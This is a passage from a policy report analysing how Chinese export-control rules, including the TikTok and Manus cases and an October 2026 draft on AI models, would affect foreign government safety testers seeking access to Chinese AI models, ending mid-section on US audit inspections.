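According to the law firm Covington, getting a licence to export restricted technology takes two steps. The exporter first gets a letter of intent from the provincial commerce department. It can make a binding commitment to export the technology, and apply for the licence itself, only after it has the letter. The applicant must be registered in China, so the UK AI Security Institute could not apply on a developer's behalf. The institute would also have to negotiate a test before the developer could commit to delivering the model.

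Weights that the catalogue does not cover fall in the free class, but a developer that sends them to London under a testing agreement would still have to register the agreement. The registration rule is hard to apply to a developer that publishes its weights (request 2), because the developer signs no contract with the people who download them.

### AI in the catalogue up to July 2025

The December 2023 edition of the catalogue, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), prohibits the export of 24 technologies, including methods for making fireworks and Xuan paper, and restricts another 110. The July 2025 revision dealt with batteries, lithium, gallium and building techniques, and CSET's list of the changes includes none to the AI entries.

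Most of those entries are in restricted item 96, "information processing technology", which has 18 control points. Most of the points concern Chinese-language technology, such as handwriting recognition and speech synthesis. Point 16 covers AI interfaces specialised for Chinese and China's minority languages, and point 18 covers the recommendation technology behind apps like TikTok. No point mentions the weights of a general-purpose model.

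The catalogue's AI interface entry covers only technology designed for Chinese and minority languages. Some accounts make the catalogue sound much wider. TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026), for example, says that core AI algorithms are restricted technologies. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, warns against this reading, and the catalogue's text supports the lawyer. Announcement No. 48, the draft of October 2026, would add AI technologies in their own right.

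Two other entries could still cause trouble for a developer. Point 6 of item 96 restricts technology for translating Chinese into foreign languages if it scores above 4.5 out of 5 on a Chinese industry test. A good general-purpose chatbot might well score that high. But Chinese companies have published the weights of many models that translate well, so MOFCOM apparently does not apply the entry to such models.

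The second entry, restricted item 95, is more relevant to safety testing. It covers "information countermeasure technology", which includes finding software vulnerabilities and writing and injecting malicious code. The item dates from 2020, before language models could do much of either. Read literally, it could cover the weights of a model trained to find flaws, or the software that steers a model through a hacking test (part of request 6). A test score alone is not a technology in the ordinary sense, so a developer could probably share one without a licence.

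### Inspections inside China

If British officials examined the model at the developer's office in Hangzhou, no file would need to leave the country. This might avoid the catalogue system, which defines export as moving technology out of China, but the system could still apply once the officials took their notes home.

If a model were a controlled item under the dual-use system, its developer would need a licence to hand it over to foreign visitors, even in the developer's own office. Under Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), export control covers both sending a controlled item abroad and the "provision" of one by a Chinese citizen or organisation to a foreigner. Controlled items include related technical materials and data. Pillsbury's *China's Export Control Law Formally Enacted* (2020) compares the provision rule with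 the American "deemed export" rule and notes that it could affect what Chinese employees tell foreign colleagues in the same company.

A model can come under dual-use controls in three ways. MOFCOM can put it on the control list. With the State Council's approval, MOFCOM can also announce a temporary control on an unlisted item for up to two years, which the 2024 regulations allow it to extend twice. Finally, a catch-all clause in Article 12 requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, should know or is notified by MOFCOM that the item may endanger national security or interests, or may be used for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. MOFCOM could therefore bring a single planned test under the licensing system by writing to the developer, without changing any list.

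CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), a translation of the 2024 regulations, sets out the licensing procedure. MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide. Time spent consulting experts or visiting the exporter or the end user doesn't count toward that limit, and the limit doesn't apply if the case goes to the State Council. An ordinary licence covers one export of a specific item to one recipient, so a developer might need a new one for each version of a model. A general licence lasts up to three years, but only companies with a record of exporting the item to fairly stable customers can apply, so a developer sending its first model to a testing body would not qualify.

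The recipient must also certify how it will use the item and promise not to change that use or pass the item to anyone else without MOFCOM's consent. CAISI would therefore need MOFCOM's consent before sharing a controlled model with another American agency. MOFCOM may also want to inspect the recipient, and the US Department of Commerce would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials check its computers.

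Article 32 limits what a developer may say about export controls. In the National People's Congress's English text, anyone in China who gives "export control-related information" to parties overseas must comply with the relevant laws, and may not give it if doing so could endanger national security or interests. The law does not define the term or limit it to China's own controls. A foreign testing body that asked which chips a developer had used for training might get no answer, because the chips could be subject to American export controls and answering could lead to sanctions on the company. The law sets no specific fine for breaking Article 32, but violations that endanger national security can be punished under other laws.

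### Is a free copy an export?

Under the catalogue system, technology export means a transfer from China to another country "through trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation", in the spokesperson's words. A foreign testing body would normally not pay for a model or invest in its developer, so a developer could argue that giving a government a free copy for a safety test is none of these.

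The dual-use regulations, which the State Council wrote in 2024, give that argument a little support. Their Article 2 expressly includes transfers by "donation, exhibition, cooperation, assistance, and other means", while the definition in the older technology regulations does not mention gifts.

But a test normally involves an agreement, shared staff time and an exchange of technical findings, which most people would call technical cooperation. Lawyers also read the older definition broadly. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* concludes that almost any transfer of technology out of mainland China must comply, whatever its form. Deng Zhishong, a partner at a Beijing law firm, has written that the key question is whether someone has provided controlled technology to foreigners "in any form" without permission (reported in Liao, 2026, *China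 to Look Into Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says*). A developer would therefore be unwise to assume that restricted technology can be sent abroad without permission if it is given away for free.

The lack of payment may make more difference to the penalty:

| | Technology export catalogue | Dual-use controls |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid transfer to a foreign government | Probably an export, as technical cooperation | An export |
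| Handover to a foreigner inside China | Probably not an export by itself | An export |
| Unlisted technology | Register the contract | Licence only under a temporary control or the catch-all clause |
| Fine for exporting without a licence | 1 to 5 times the illegal income | 5 to 10 times the turnover; 500,000 to 5 million yuan if turnover is below 500,000 yuan or there is none |

A developer that gave restricted technology away would have no illegal income, so its fine under the older rules could be zero, though Clifford Chance notes that criminal liability is possible. The Export Control Law avoids this problem by setting a minimum fine. It also lets MOFCOM refuse the company's licence applications for five years and bar the staff responsible from export work for the same period. For a company that sells hardware or software abroad, these restrictions could cost far more than the fine.

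It is unclear whether API access (request 1) counts as technology export, because the developer sends answers and keeps the technology. Clifford Chance lists "technical services" as a form of technology export. But if every chatbot answer were such a service, Chinese companies would export technology each time a foreign customer used their models. The ordinary reading is that the customer buys the output, not the technology. That reading is weaker when the interface also exposes the model's internals.

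### TikTok and the August 2020 revision

TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a company with its main operations in China, and much of its appeal came from the algorithm that chooses the next video for each user. In August 2020 President Trump signed an order banning transactions with ByteDance, to take effect in 45 days. The same month, the US government told ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

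On 28 August, three weeks after the order banning transactions, MOFCOM revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. According to Clifford Chance, the additions to the restricted list included AI interactive interface technology and "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis". The second item describes TikTok's algorithm well, so ByteDance could no longer sell the algorithm to an American buyer without a licence from MOFCOM.

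MOFCOM probably did not rewrite the whole catalogue for TikTok. The item numbers in CSET's translation show the year each technology joined the list, and the 2020 additions also include drones, cryptographic chips, lasers and cashmere goats. Officials are very unlikely to have prepared all these entries in three weeks. They may have added the recommendation entry late, or published a nearly finished revision at a useful moment. In either case, the new rule applied to a sale that was already under discussion.

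MOFCOM kept the recommendation entry when it next revised the catalogue, in December 2023, and described it in more detail. The entry now refers to technology based on "continuous training and optimization with massive data". Its examples include learning users' preferences, sensing them in real time, matching them with content and running the large computer systems that support this. The recommendation entry has no language limit, but the same revision narrowed the AI interface entry to Chinese and minority languages, so an interface for English speakers became free to export.

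The technology also remained restricted rather than prohibited, so exporting it required a licence. This let Beijing offer to approve a sale on terms it liked, which it could not have done under a prohibition.

Congress passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A year later ByteDance and a group of investors set up a joint venture for the business. American investors hold the majority and ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, according to Chambers.

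This settled who owns the business, but Chinese export law covers the algorithm separately. Technology export includes selling technology, licensing patents, handing over technical secrets and providing technical services. However small its stake, ByteDance would therefore need a licence from MOFCOM to supply the venture with restricted technology from China, and probably also to provide its engineers' know-how to keep it running.

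MOFCOM can restrict the export of a technology after talks about it have started, as it did with TikTok's algorithm. A foreign request for an AI model, such as one from CAISI, could prompt the same response. A testing agreement that needed no licence when negotiations began might need one by the time the two sides signed it.

### The order to unwind the Manus deal

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. Engineers in Beijing and Wuhan developed it, and its makers released it in March 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters to Singapore. It laid off most of its staff in China and took about 40 core technical employees with it, according to Liao. The agent relied mainly on Anthropic's Claude, so Manus had no frontier model of its own for the Chinese government to protect.

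In late December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The seller was registered in Singapore, and Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain.

On 8 January 2026, MOFCOM said it and other departments would assess the deal. It listed the rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. The NDRC, the economic planning agency, gave its decision on 27 April. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported in one sentence that the office for security review of foreign investment had prohibited foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, "in accordance with laws and regulations".

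The statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, as Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted. Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law".

The only firm clue to the legal basis is that the decision came from the office that administers the 2020 measures on security review of foreign investment. These measures cover direct and indirect investment in China. In fields such as key technologies and important internet services, they apply when a foreign investor gains actual control. Under the Foreign Investment Law, a company cannot challenge a security review decision in court or ask for administrative reconsideration.

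Several accounts explain why Beijing objected. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) says the NDRC saw Manus's move to Singapore, which transferred staff, training data and intellectual property, as a way to avoid Chinese oversight. TechNode says the parties reportedly skipped the procedures for exporting technology and data. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) adds that Beijing wanted to keep an American rival from acquiring a promising company. These explanations are plausible, but none of them appears in the order. Chambers distinguishes the security review, which the government applied, from the technology and data rules, which MOFCOM only promised to assess. The Manus case is therefore not a precedent for how MOFCOM interprets the catalogue.

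The law firm O'Melveny notes that the NDRC's order referred to the Manus "project" and not to a particular company, as if to show that the regulator was looking past the Singapore registration to the Chinese business behind it. Chambers reconstructs the reasoning similarly: the research began in China, the same team and product moved abroad, and Meta's purchase prompted regulators to look back at the whole history. This reasoning is coherent, but it leaves unclear how much of a company must have come from China for Beijing to claim authority over it.

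Meta had closed the deal and built Manus into some of its tools by the time of the order. Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, reported in June that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. In August, Manus told users that it would be independent again and would delete some of the data from the Meta period, which they could back up first and restore later. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the separation a rare unwinding of a cross-border technology deal.

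Beijing could press both Meta and Manus even though they were abroad. The US commission puts Meta's 2024 revenue from Chinese advertisers at $18 billion. It says China barred Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, from leaving the country, but Chambers cites a newspaper report that officials had advised two executives not to travel, without a formal ban. MOFCOM said in April that it was unaware of the matter.

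### From takeovers to tests

A safety test gives the foreign government no shares in the developer or control over it, so the foreign investment review that stopped the Manus deal would not apply. But the other rules MOFCOM listed in January could apply, especially those on technology exports and data.

Both cases suggest that Beijing is willing to act late. It restricted TikTok's algorithm when a sale was already looming and cancelled Meta's purchase of Manus four months after the announcement. Acting late works less well for model weights because, although Meta could return a company and switch off shared systems, Chinese officials could not confirm that a foreign government had deleted every copy of a model. They therefore have a strong reason to intervene before a developer transfers weights, but less reason to intervene before it grants API access, which it can cut off at any time.

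Moving abroad only partly frees a developer from China's export controls. The Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *Understanding China's Export Control Law* explains that the law covers transfers by Chinese citizens and entities to foreigners anywhere in the world. If a developer moved to Singapore, a Chinese engineer there would need a licence to give a British official a controlled item, just as a colleague in Hangzhou would. Article 44 also lets China hold foreign organisations liable for breaches that endanger its security. China could hardly enforce this against a foreign government, but a private evaluator with staff or customers in China would have to take it seriously.

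The Manus order does not mean Beijing opposes all foreign business by AI companies. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a Chinese commentary, called the decision unusual in its timing and force but denied that it was a ban on AI companies going abroad. MOFCOM's spokesperson said in January that the government supports lawful international technology cooperation. But according to the US commission, Beijing has also ordered the AI company MiroMind not to relocate and has given similar warnings to Moonshot and StepFun, two large-model developers that were considering share listings. A company that has received such a warning will probably ask Beijing before letting a foreign government test an unreleased model, even if its lawyers find that nothing in the catalogue applies.

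## The October 2026 draft export controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue. Twenty-three of them concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries want to prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. Most of the announcement is only a draft, but it immediately required companies to register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the listed technologies.

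For a foreign testing body, the draft would most affect request 4, which is for a copy of unreleased weights. The draft would require a licence to send the weights of a leading general-purpose model abroad. No entry in the current catalogue clearly requires one. MOFCOM has also said that giving foreigners access to a restricted model through an API is not an export of the model, which the older rules left unclear.

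### From the July talks to the draft

On 21 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that regulators led by MOFCOM were consulting Chinese AI and chip companies about tighter export controls. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the companies. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* added that the measures might go into the next revision of the catalogue. A week before the Financial Times report, Moonshot had introduced Kimi K3, one of several Chinese models closing the gap with the leading American ones. Chinese companies therefore had more to protect than in 2023, when MOFCOM last revised the AI entries.

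The ministries had started work before the talks became public. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and asked research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies to assess it. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions, told the account that the details of some AI entries kept changing as the industry developed, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' suggestions. The source is sympathetic to the government, but the exemptions in the draft do look like ones that companies selling AI abroad would have asked for.

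The Manus affair probably also played a part. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, published in the magazine *Nanfengchuang*, argues that it pushed Beijing to turn case-by-case intervention into standing rules. The timing fits, since the NDRC cancelled Meta's purchase of Manus in April. A State Council regulation on outbound investment followed on 1 July. According to Rong, the regulation governs how companies move abroad, and the catalogue lists the technology they may not take with them.

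Beijing's public statements that summer left room for either a strict or a loose policy. In July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and sharing. His next point, as Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Some observers concluded from the call for sharing that China had chosen openness, but Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

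### What the draft would prohibit and restrict

The details are in an annex to the announcement. The table lists the main AI entries, based on MOFCOM's published answers, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and Rong's summary of the annex.

| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models, by training data | Models trained on core data | Models trained on important data |
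| Large models, by size or ability | None | Models with at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten |
| AI agents | High-performing agents built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that reach set figures for planning, teamwork or tool use |
| Hacking technology | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |
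| Chips and clusters | None | Design of AI chips; fast connections between chips or machines in large clusters |

A model is restricted if it meets any one of the three tests of size or ability. The restriction covers its weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and training methods. A foreign testing body could therefore be asking for restricted technology even if it asked only how a developer had trained a model.

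Rong names three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks among the world's top ten. Of these four, only ERNIE 5.0 is fully closed. If the draft became law, Baidu would need a licence to give the UK AI Security Institute a copy of it.

Yuyuan Tantian points out that the tests based on training data apply to models of any size. A small medical model could need an export licence if its developer had trained it on important data, such as sensitive national health statistics. The draft makes an exception at 0.1 per cent, presumably for models whose training data contain no more than that share of important data. On that reading, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) could qualify with up to 40 billion tokens of important data, about as much text as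 several hundred thousand books. The limit would be much lower for a small specialised model trained on less text.

Developers will find these data tests hard to apply, because China has no single national list of important data. A company can easily count its model's parameters, but it may not know whether a regulator would consider some of its training data important. The entries also describe the models they cover as ones that "provide services" after such training. A developer could argue that this excludes an unreleased model, but that would be a weak argument to rely on when sending the weights to a foreign government.

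### A model below the compute line

Suppose the Hangzhou developer trained its unreleased model on 40 trillion tokens, and the model has 1.5 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them (the "active" parameters) for each token. Many recent models work this way because it makes them cheaper to run.

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the active parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. For this model the sum is:

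6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about an eighth of the draft's limit of 10²⁶. With the same training data, the model would need more than 400 billion active parameters to reach the limit. The estimate leaves out any later reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but that stage would have to use over seven times as much compute as the first for the total to reach the limit. The model also has fewer than 2 trillion parameters, but the draft still restricts it if it ranks ninth in the world.

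The top-ten test would thus catch efficient models that the numerical limits miss, but it is much harder to apply. An unreleased model does not appear on any public leaderboard, so the developer would have to estimate its rank from internal tests. Rankings also differ between leaderboards. If a leaderboard counts every version of a model separately, a few American companies could fill most of the ten places, and a strong Chinese model could rank fifteenth.

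A model's rank can also change while its weights stay the same. The Hangzhou model might fall from ninth in March to fourteenth in June because competitors released better models. The developer could then send it abroad without a licence, unless another entry covered it. But foreign testing bodies are most interested in models that are new and near the top, so request 4 would nearly always need a licence for the models they most want.

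### Agents and hacking tools

The figures for agents are unusually specific. In Rong's summary, the draft restricts agent technology that does any of the following:

- breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in the breakdown and at least 90 per cent success on the steps;
- coordinates at least 60 agents at once, which finish within twice the time of a single agent and agree at least 85 per cent of the time;
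- works with at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one at least 90 per cent of the time and succeeding at least 90 per cent of the time when it combines three or more.

The limit for planning could restrict even an agent that fails most long tasks. If an agent succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it completes a chain of 20 steps only about 12 per cent of the time.

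The draft controls could restrict the sharing of test methods (request 6). To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or order laboratory supplies, evaluators connect it to software that lets it plan, use tools and try again after a mistake. A good version of that software could meet the draft's thresholds for planning or tool use. A Chinese institute could describe its test to foreign colleagues, but might need a licence to send them the software unless it had already published it.

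The draft bans the export of agents that meet a performance threshold and were built mainly for sensitive work. A developer that adapted its agent to run power grids could not send that version to a foreign tester, even if the ordinary version needed only a licence.

The current catalogue restricts technology for finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. The draft adds separate entries for AI, which would require a licence for exporting technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery and ban exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. In published answers, MOFCOM's spokesperson said that others could use the latter to attack critical infrastructure or defence and government systems, and that it could endanger all of humanity if non-state groups obtained it.

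The scope of these entries is unclear. The entry on malicious code probably covers only systems that someone has built or trained to generate it. Any strong coding model can write some malicious code, so a broader reading would prohibit the export of nearly every leading model. The ministries can't intend that, because the same draft makes open releases easy to export. But even the narrower reading could cover the tools of a thorough safety evaluation. To learn the worst a model can do, evaluators may train away its refusals and give it attack software, which produces a system for generating malicious code. A Chinese laboratory might be allowed to report how well such a system performed but not to share the system with any foreign testing body.

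### Where a service becomes an export

According to the ministry's answer, which Yicai published in full, the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. The answer applies that test to several ways in which foreigners use Chinese models. Together with the announcement's rules on open releases, it gives this picture for a model in the restricted class:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
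|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | Not an export of the model |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, but an automatic licence can apply |
| Copy on somebody else's servers abroad | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| New open release | Export, but an automatic licence applies |
| Weights already published | Outside the controls |

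The answer about APIs helps with requests 1 and 3. It does not distinguish between released and unreleased models, or between customers and governments. Taken at face value, it would allow the Hangzhou developer to let British officials query its unreleased model over the network without an export licence, although the rules on data and secrets would still apply.

The developer should not rely too heavily on the answer. It came from a ministry spokesperson, and the main text of the announcement does not mention APIs. The answer also refers only to *restricted* models, so it gives no clear protection to API access to a model trained on core data, which would be in the prohibited class. The spokesperson was presumably thinking of an ordinary API that returns text. If testers can also see the model's internal calculations, or retrain it and keep the result, MOFCOM could reasonably conclude that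 some technology has been transferred.

The exemption for lightweight versions shows that officials do not apply their own test strictly, since a company that installs a small model on a phone in Germany still sends the weights out of China. MOFCOM probably considers these versions too weak to worry about, and a foreign testing body would learn little about the full model from them for the same reason.

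The rule on overseas clouds may be more useful. MOFCOM offers an automatic licence for a copy on the developer's own cloud abroad because it regards such a copy as relatively easy to control. The Hangzhou developer could put its model on its own servers in Singapore and let CAISI test it through an API, without giving CAISI the weights. The test logs would be stored outside China from the start, so the Data Security Law's approval rule might not apply to them. But the developer would need to own a suitable data centre or persuade MOFCOM that rented servers count as its own cloud.

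Sending the weights to CAISI's computers would need an ordinary licence, under the same two-step procedure as any restricted technology. The ministry does not offer foreign safety testers an easier route in its answers. The closest thing to one is probably the automatic licence for joint research that uses resources abroad. A joint test on British computers might qualify, though the drafters were more likely thinking of companies with foreign laboratories.

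### Private copies and open releases

The draft would make it easier to publish a model openly than to send a private copy to a foreign government. The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. New open releases get an automatic licence, which MOFCOM says basically lets companies export as soon as they file. Caixin's (财新网) *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) summarises both rules the same way.

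This makes more sense as industrial policy than as a measure meant solely to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands, since anyone can download an open model. Open releases have won Chinese companies users and developers worldwide, while a private copy for a foreign government brings them nothing. The ministries may also want to avoid a fight with the companies, several of which depend on open releases to compete with richer American rivals.

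Request 2 therefore remains the easiest of the six. Yuyuan Tantian even presents outside testing as an advantage of open models. The account argues that testing a model for dangers costs far less than training one, so more research institutes and even government departments can test open models and reproduce their safety problems. The passage mainly attacks the American idea that only the leading companies can judge the risks, but a foreign testing body could still quote it to a nervous Chinese developer.

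The exclusion covers only what a developer has actually published. Most companies that publish weights keep their training code and earlier checkpoints, and these would still be restricted if the model met one of the tests. Suppose a foreign testing body finds that a published model is good at designing toxins and wants to know when in training the ability appeared. It would need the checkpoints, and the developer would need a licence to send them. (If the testers only wanted a version without refusals, they could make one themselves from the published weights.)

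Even an automatic licence also gives MOFCOM some control, because the developer has to tell the ministry about a release before it happens, at least for models in the restricted class. Officials could then informally ask for a delay, or stop granting such licences automatically. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is allowing open models to be released for now but showing that it could stop them.

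### Registration since 16 October

The registration rule will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. It includes exports that a company had started but not finished on 16 October, so a testing agreement from September could fall under it if the developer had not yet delivered everything. The announcement requires registration when:

- a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad;
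- a company licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- the owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign party;
- MOFCOM requires registration in some other case, by notice or similar means.

The rule on foreign owners and controllers would fit a takeover like Meta's purchase of Manus. A safety test is more likely to count as licensing. If the Hangzhou developer let the UK institute use a copy of its weights for three months, the developer would be licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, even if it charged no fee. API access doesn't fall into any of the first three categories, so it needs no registration unless MOFCOM specifically asks for it.

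The developer registers online and gives details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the export. The announcement mentions no waiting period or grounds for refusing a registration. MOFCOM said it wanted to learn which technologies companies need to export and to prevent possible risks, and it cited Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as its authority. Until the ministries adopt the draft, the new rule requires only registration, even for technology whose export they intend to prohibit, although the existing catalogue and other laws still apply.

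Notifying MOFCOM in advance is a modest burden for an ordinary business deal. With a safety test, however, the ministry would learn that a foreign government is about to receive a leading Chinese model. It could then use its other powers, such as the catch-all clause of the Export Control Law, before the developer finished the transfer.

The first reported registrations were by DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that both had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an approval, but the announcement requires only registration. The article also points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the company had not newly gained permission to operate abroad.

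The two cases also show that the rule can work for open releases. The form includes a question about who will receive the technology, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot know the answer. Officials and the companies evidently found a way to handle this within days.

These two cases are weak evidence of how MOFCOM would treat safety tests. The ministry had good reason to process two well-known companies quickly, and to let a state-media account publicise the result, while foreign customers worried about losing access to Chinese models. The draft also favours open releases. No comparable case shows how MOFCOM would treat a company that registered a private transfer of unreleased weights to the US or British government.

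### Objections and the ministry's replies

Companies have mostly objected in private. TechRepublic reported in July that people in the industry had warned regulators about tighter controls, and the Dacheng lawyers said companies had raised concerns in meetings. The obvious commercial worry is that foreign customers will avoid Chinese models if they think Beijing may cut off their access. Thorbecke thinks the consequences could be enormous for the Chinese AI industry and even worse for the start-ups and research institutions abroad that rely on its models.

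MOFCOM replied that most AI technology would remain free to export. It said that the ministries had consulted the main companies beforehand, and that the controls did not cover products made with the listed technologies. Together with the exemption for APIs and apps, this addresses the worry about sales fairly well. But the ministries can revise the catalogue whenever they choose, so the worry that the terms could change remains.

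Clarity is a more practical problem. The Dacheng lawyers said that companies now wanted more specific guidance on how to comply. MOFCOM says that most entries have precise technical limits, and Yuyuan Tantian argues that companies no longer have to guess what regulators want. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also describes the proposed restrictions as more clearly defined. The limits on compute and parameters are clear, but much less so the top-ten test and the tests based on training data, where two careful lawyers could easily give different advice about the same model.

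Fixed limits also go out of date. At least three Chinese models already exceed 2 trillion parameters, and a limit that covers only the largest models today may cover fairly ordinary ones in two years. MOFCOM has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, as it did in the 2023 revision, which deleted 34 entries. But the draft proposing those deletions came more than two years after the 2020 edition, which is a long time in AI.

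The ministry says the revision is routine and not directed at any country, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) repeats this description. Other reports see the revision as part of the rivalry with the United States. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of tools that matter in its competition with Washington, and Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) calls it China's answer to American chip controls. Even *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, describes it as a clear signal of China's resolve to protect its core technologies, which is more than one would expect of a routine update.

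The draft's limits apply to every destination, unlike the American rules that Yuyuan Tantian criticises for sorting countries into groups. But Xinhua reports that MOFCOM also promised "more convenience and support" for some exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China has promoted. The promise covers exports needed for training and capacity building, sharing technology and writing common rules. A government that wanted to test a Chinese model could try to fit its request into one of these categories, but only if it were a member.

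### How soon the draft could become law

The public could comment until 15 November 2026. The ministries asked for views on the range of technologies, the numerical limits, the controls and the easier procedures, so almost any part of the draft could still change. There was no sign of a final text by early December, but it would have been unusually quick to issue one by then.

The last two revisions took much longer. For the July 2025 edition, MOFCOM took comments from 2 January to 1 February and published the final catalogue on 15 July, according to *中国における EV 用電池正極材料等の製造技術等の輸出規制について* (2025), a note by CISTEC, a Japanese export control centre. The December 2023 edition came out about a year after its draft. At the same pace, the AI controls would become final between late April and October 2027, though the ministries may move faster because AI is changing so quickly.

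The 2023 revision also gives companies some reason to hope that the final rules will be looser than the draft. In *因时而变* (2024), the law firm Han Kun compared the draft of that revision with the final text and found that the ministries had narrowed or clarified several new entries on advanced technology after hearing from industry. The firm expected the changes to help internet and AI companies in particular. In the 2026 draft, the obvious candidates for similar changes are the top-ten test and the entries on important data.

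A developer that signs a two-year testing agreement now should expect the licence requirement to take effect partway through. The new catalogue may change little if the agreement relies on API access. But if the agreement promises copies of future weights, MOFCOM may later forbid the developer to deliver them, so the agreement should make each delivery conditional on a licence.

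## Two foreign regulators that sought Chinese company records

Chinese officials have a good deal of discretion over what foreigners may see, and two disputes over company records give some idea of how they use it. In 2022 China let American inspectors read audit files that it had kept from them for more than a decade. In August 2026 it told companies and individuals not to help with the European Commission's demands for information from China about the retailer JD.com. Neither case involved an AI model, but in both a foreign authority wanted to check what Chinese companies said about themselves against records held in China.

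### Why American inspectors wanted the files

A company that sells shares on an American exchange must hire an outside accounting firm to check its accounts. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee these firms. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's finished audits and read the working papers, which record the auditors' evidence and reasoning. For a Chinese company, most of those papers are in China.

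In 2022 about 200 Chinese companies, together worth around $1.3 trillion, traded on American exchanges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). More than 30 accounting firms based in China audited them. China was the outlier among the more than 50 jurisdictions where the PCAOB inspects firms.

In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules that limited American access to audit documents, citing national security. The PCAOB signed a memorandum with China's finance ministry in 2013 and began trial inspections in 2016, but it soon decided it was not seeing enough, and the talks stalled. In 2021 the Data Security Law added another obstacle by requiring approval to share data with foreign authorities.

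China's top securities official, Yi Huiman, said in June 2020 that China had never stopped companies from giving audit papers to foreign regulators. The CSRC said in August that it had been proposing joint inspections since 2019 (Caixin Global, 2020). The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who would control an inspection.

Congress settled the dispute by threatening a trading ban. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, the PCAOB had to determine whether Chinese authorities were preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. If they were, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to identify the companies that used those firms. If a company was identified three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in its shares.

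The PCAOB first found obstruction in 2021, so the bans would have started in 2024. The Senate had passed a bill to bring them forward by a year. By mid-December 2022 the SEC had identified 172 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and JD.com, according to Quartz.

### The agreement of August 2022

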